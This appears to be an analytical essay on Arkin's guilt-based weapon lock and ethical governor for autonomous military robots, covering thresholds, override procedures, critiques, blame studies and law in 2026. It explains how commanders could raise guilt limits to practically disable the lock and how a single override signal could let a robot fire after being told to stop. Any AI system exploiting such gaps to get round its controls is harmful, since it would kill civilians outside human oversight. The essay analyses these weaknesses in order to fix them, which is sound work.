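Small changes to these settings can together let a robot kill more civilians before it locks its weapons. With the designers' placeholder values, a robot on a mission of medium importance locks them after three attacks that each unexpectedly kill one civilian, if nothing else affects its guilt score. If its commander grades the same mission as highly important and doubles the guilt limit to 200, it locks them after eight such attacks. The commander can make both changes without altering the software or breaking any rule in the published design.

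### Signing for the mission

The responsibility advisor is the component that makes people accept responsibility for what the robot does. In the prototype that Arkin and colleagues built, an operator enters his name, military ID number and the date of his last training, and the software checks these against a server. He picks a mission from a library that a commander has already approved. The software then shows him, one at a time, the obligations that would lead the robot to use lethal force, along with news stories about similar cases. It then shows him any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility.

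Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype on two missions, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. One mission was the funeral. The other came from a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents, killing two, and the pilot then receives an order to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the right warnings both times, about cultural property for the funeral and about prisoners for the helicopter attack.

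That confirms that the software finds the right text, but not that an operator in a hurry would read it. People routinely click through terms without reading them. Arkin and colleagues planned to test the more important question of whether advised users obey the laws of war more closely than unadvised ones.

The screens also leave out the guilt limit. An operator could sign for the robot without learning how many people it may kill by mistake before it stops. The designers could fix this by adding a line for the operator to accept, such as "this robot will lock after three unforeseen civilian deaths".

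### Lifting a restriction

The advisor also handles overrides, which can grant or withdraw the robot's permission to fire. A single operator can withdraw it immediately, without giving a reason.

Making the robot fire after the governor has refused takes much longer. The operator first has to read an explanation of each prohibition he would be breaking and tick it off. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must then send separate approvals in the right order. The system records the override and notifies lawyers in the US military and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues then regard the robot as an extension of the soldiers who overrode it, no longer as autonomous, and say those soldiers must accept all responsibility for what it does.

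They take the case for allowing an override from Walzer, who thought a commander might have to break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and then bear the guilt himself. But they generally advise against overrides and suggest it may be wiser to leave them out, so that the robot can err only by not firing. Without an override, nobody could lift the guilt lock during a mission, even to defend soldiers under attack.

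The published override logic could let a robot fire after its operator has told it to stop. It uses one signal that reverses whatever the governor has decided. If the governor permits an attack and the operator presses stop, the robot holds its fire. But if a civilian then walks into view and the governor withdraws its permission while the stop signal is still on, the signal reverses that refusal and the robot may fire. Separate signals for stopping and firing would prevent this. Arkin may have intended them, since he told Communications of the ACM that the stop would be like a big red button.

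The procedure also works better for prohibitions than for the guilt lock. An operator who overrides the ban on attacking a cemetery can read which prohibition he is about to violate. A locked robot may have broken no prohibition, so the screen should instead list the attacks that raised its guilt score and the people killed in them.

A commander who can raise the guilt limit hardly needs an override. Two people must approve an override for a single forbidden attack, but the published procedure requires neither a second approval nor a message to lawyers when somebody raises the limit before a mission. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 would practically disable the weapon lock. Changing any of the adaptor's numbers should require the same two approvals as an override and leave the same record.

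### The owner of the steam engine

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks that armies would want to weaken such controls. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he attacks the comparison with a steam engine's governor that gave the ethical governor its name. Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, interviewed him about the same problem. Put together, his argument runs roughly as follows:

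1. A governor controls a machine only if the people who build, adjust and run it want it to work.
2. The owner of a steam engine does want this, because an engine that runs too fast can wreck itself and his factory.
3. Morality is impartial, so a moral governor that worked would sometimes favour the enemy, for example by stopping an attack that the army wanted to make.
4. The army that wants to make the attack also pays for the governor, writes its rules and runs the robot.
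5. The army therefore has a reason to install a version that favours its own side, and because the software is secret, nobody outside can check.
6. So nobody should count on a governor of this kind to control the robot.

Matthias wrote about the governor, but his argument applies even more strongly to the guilt limit. The governor's prohibitions come partly from treaties that anyone can read, whereas no treaty mentions a guilt limit. A commander whose robots keep locking has an obvious reason to raise the limit, and the civilians who would benefit from a low one have no say. The army also supplies much of the evidence used to compute guilt, so it can keep a robot's score low by not sending anyone to count the dead.

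Matthias also objects that the governor treats morality as correcting deviations from a standard, which leaves out conscience and dissent. In the interview, he points to Germans who refused orders under the Third Reich and to soldiers who would not fire on their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. Arkin and colleagues want their robot to refuse unethical orders, but it can refuse only what its rules forbid, and the government that gives the order may also have written the rules. A dictator could also raise a robot's guilt limit so high that its weapons never locked, a control he does not have over his soldiers' guilt.

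He is less convincing about contradictions in the rules. He cites rules of engagement for Kosovo that protected civilian objects but made enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets, which he takes to include airliners. In Arkin's design, any prohibition that applies stops the attack, so a robot that recognised an airliner as civilian would not fire. His stronger objection is that military officials write the rules in secret, and nobody can identify those officials afterwards or hold them to account.

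Anyone who controls a robot's software could do more than adjust a limit. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) found in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that such a person can alter the robot's ethical behaviour. They conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that government regulation is also needed.

### Law, logs and inspectors

Matthias goes too far in claiming that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible. Armies have their own reasons to avoid killing civilians. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the military worries about war crimes charges, its soldiers' morale and hostility among local people. These worries give an army some interest in a guilt limit that works. But charges and damaged morale depend on people finding out about the deaths, so an army could also respond by recording fewer of them.

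A commander also has legal duties to civilians, which the owner of a steam engine did not have towards his rivals. If he raised the guilt limit after learning that a robot had repeatedly misjudged its attacks, a court could treat this as evidence of recklessness. But the case would first have to reach a court, and the army usually investigates its own commanders.

Logs would make such a case easier to prove. The system should record who set each number, when they set it, and the robot's score at the time. The log would do little good if only the commander's own side read it, so the plan to notify international authorities of overrides matters, though an army would be more likely to drop that part of the plan than any other.

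Inspection by outsiders is the most direct answer to Matthias, and the history of steam power supports it. In the nineteenth century, crews of American steamboats sometimes held down the safety valves on their boilers to go faster, even though an explosion could kill them. So the people who ran steam engines did not always want restraint either. The Steamboat Act of 1852 let federal inspectors put a safety valve beyond the crew's control. An inspector could likewise set and lock the guilt limit before the robot reached the commander.

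Matthias wants independent outsiders to build the moral component and the public to be able to read its code. He asks whether even the enemy could see it, since the enemy has an interest in moral treatment. But an enemy who knew that three unexpected deaths would disarm a robot could try to cause them. Inspectors could instead work under secrecy, and the army could publish how often its robots' weapons locked without revealing the thresholds. That would not satisfy Matthias, who doubts that independent construction and public code will ever be achieved and would prefer an international ban on building such robots. His argument is a good reason not to let commanders control the guilt limit. Governments have had no such limit so far, and whether they would agree to keep it from commanders is a political question.

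### Who is responsible

Arkin and colleagues think people, not the robot, should answer for what it does. They discuss the Nuremberg trials, where following orders excused a soldier only if he believed that the act was permissible and that it was the only reasonable thing to do. They think it would be fairly easy to show that a robot met both conditions, because people can inspect what it "believes". Responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded the robot, because they controlled those beliefs. It also falls on whoever wrote the rules of engagement and whoever translated them into code.

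Matthias had raised a problem for this in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. If a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to blame them for what they could not control. In the interview, he compares an accident with such a machine to an earthquake that brings down a properly built house.

Arkin and colleagues reply that their ethical components do not learn in this way. The adaptor may change the robot's prohibitions only between missions and in a form people can read, and the advisor must explain each change before the next mission. This is a good reply for the adaptor, whose rules and weights anyone with access can inspect, but it does not cover the rest of the robot. If the robot recognises its targets with a neural network trained on millions of images, nobody may be able to explain why it mistook a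 wedding for a militia. The gap would then remain in the robot's perception, even if people can read its guilt score.

Making an operator sign for the robot does not close this gap, because signing gives him no more control. It could also shift blame to the wrong person. A sergeant who typed his name on the last screen is easy to identify after a massacre, while the engineer who chose the weights and the general who raised the limit may never have signed anything. Arkin and colleagues concede that it would be naïve to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility. They could improve the advisor by requiring everyone who sets a number to sign for it.

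### Whom people blame

In Arkin's survey for the Army, 49% of participants thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, 59% thought sympathy would be, and 75% opposed anger. These figures do not show that participants would endorse the adaptor, because the survey closed about two years before the prototype appeared, and participants may have imagined a robot that feels guilt rather than one that keeps a running total of it.

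The participants blamed robots less than any other party for lethal mistakes, but 40% still held an autonomous robot responsible to a significant or very significant extent. They blamed an autonomous robot twice as much as one under a soldier's control, and they also blamed its designer more. Autonomy seems to shift blame from the soldier to the robot and its maker, even without any mention of artificial guilt.

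Only 11% of these mostly technology-friendly participants were women. Americans were less willing than others to give military robots emotions, and people with little experience of firearms were more willing to give them guilt. People with military experience assigned the least blame to anyone. A different mix of participants could easily have produced different percentages.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, ran an experiment on blame in a civilian setting. They gave each of 513 people in the United States one of twelve versions of a story about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either dry weather made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or rain diluted it and nobody did. Participants rated Jarvis's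 conduct on scales from 1 to 7.

What Jarvis knew affected the ratings most. Participants judged the act about equally wrong whoever committed it, and attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee. But participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company when people fell ill. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although this difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and was not significant when it did not.

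Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that, after real harm, people look for a human who is truly responsible. If they are right, people may resist attempts to shift blame to a robot when it matters most. But the participants rated only Jarvis, not his programmers or the farm that used him, so the experiment cannot show who received the blame that Jarvis did not. It also had no version in which the robot registered guilt.

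The result still matters for the adaptor, because human criticism can raise its guilt score. If people criticise a robot less after it has done serious harm, their criticism will raise the score least when a high score is most needed. Stuart and Kneer similarly worry that robots that learn from blame might come to prefer riskier actions. The adaptor also counts casualties directly, which gives it some protection.

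### Whether talk of guilt makes killing easier to accept

Critics of ethical robots suspect that moral language mainly reassures the public. Matthias points out that the Army paid for Arkin's research and is therefore not surprised that Arkin reports success. The funding is a reason to check the results carefully, but not evidence that they are wrong. Arkin and colleagues themselves warned in print that their parameter values are arbitrary and admitted that the technology is not ready.

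In *Mors ex Machina*, Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, who study organisations, draw on the idea that large organisations spread responsibility so thinly that no member feels it. They argue that the idea of "ethical warrior robots" makes civilian deaths seem like a technical fault that better machines will cure, rather than an inevitable part of war. They compare this to claims that American drone strikes are precise. By one count they cite, the number of people killed for each important target in northern Pakistan rose from five or six in 2002–4 to 147 in 2009–10, while officials kept stressing how carefully they chose their targets.

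Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, sees a similar danger in how armies now decide how much civilian harm to permit. She argues that they increasingly treat this as a calculation that serves speed and scale. The adaptor is an extreme example of what concerns her because it expresses a civilian's death in points, though her criticism is not about robot guilt.

In a reply that Bloomfield and Vurdubakis quote, Arkin says scientists have a responsibility to look for technology that reduces "human inhumanity to other people". People already commit atrocities in war, so refusing to work on the problem would not make anyone blameless. He could add that his design identifies the people responsible and never counts the robot among them.

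This is a good defence of trying to build restraints, but it does not require calling one of them guilt. The charge about language remains unproven, because none of these critics tested whether the word affects anyone's judgement. Researchers could test this by describing the same mistaken bombing to two groups, telling one that the robot's "guilt" had risen and the other that its "error score" had. They could then ask both groups how much they blamed the commander and whether they approved of using such robots.

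In Arkin's survey, 69% of respondents believed that robots would make wars easier to start. If the word "guilt" made governments or voters more comfortable with sending robots to war, the additional deaths could outnumber those the weapon lock prevented. Calling the variable an error score would avoid that risk without changing how the robot behaves, so the designers have little reason to keep calling it guilt.

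### The law in late 2026

The main duties under the laws of war apply before an attack. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect the harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

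A guilt score cannot satisfy the duty to take every feasible precaution, because it rises only after the robot has done harm or somebody has criticised it. But it can affect what the duty requires next. A commander who sees a robot's score jump has evidence that its forecasts are wrong, and he could hardly claim to have met the duty if he sent the robot out again unchanged. This counts in the adaptor's favour, but it also gives a commander who would rather not have such evidence a reason to do without an adaptor.

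The necessity factor is harder to reconcile with the law. An important target can justify more expected harm to civilians, but it does not excuse a careless forecast of that harm. In the adaptor, the necessity factor reduces all guilt, including guilt from a bad forecast.

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dated January 2023. *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* (Bain, 2026) cites it as current guidance. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but those that would select and attack people without further human intervention need special certification. The department also wants its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means people can detect unintended behaviour and switch off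 a system that shows it. The adaptor does something close to this automatically, though the policy does not call for a guilt score.

States have also been discussing these weapons for years at the United Nations in Geneva. On 3 September 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems issued a report that made progress towards an agreement. It describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. It states that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. People may exercise this control indirectly and in advance, but they must use judgement to decide which measures the law requires.

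On that wording, a guilt limit that a commander chose before a mission could count as one measure of control, but a default value that nobody had examined would be much harder to defend. The report is not a treaty, and it does not require states to build any particular restraint into their weapons.

### Whether anyone uses it

No armed force is publicly known to use a guilt mechanism. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in their work and get "little or no feedback", although the Defense Department had kept talking to him. Machines that reason explicitly about ethics remain rare even in laboratories. Winfield (2025) says this is partly because they are hard to build.

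Some newer weapons would also be hard to fit with an adaptor. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry claimed that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has confirmed the claim. A Ukrainian manufacturer described launching such a drone into an area and then having no connection to the drone and no video from it. An operator could not override that drone, and its makers could not learn from it whom it had killed.

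Many attack drones also destroy themselves when they hit their target. A separate guilt score for each of these drones would be useless, because one that killed the wrong person would have no later attack to restrict. To restrain them, an army would have to keep a single score shared by all drones with the same software, send someone to count the dead, and stop launching the drones when the score passed the limit.
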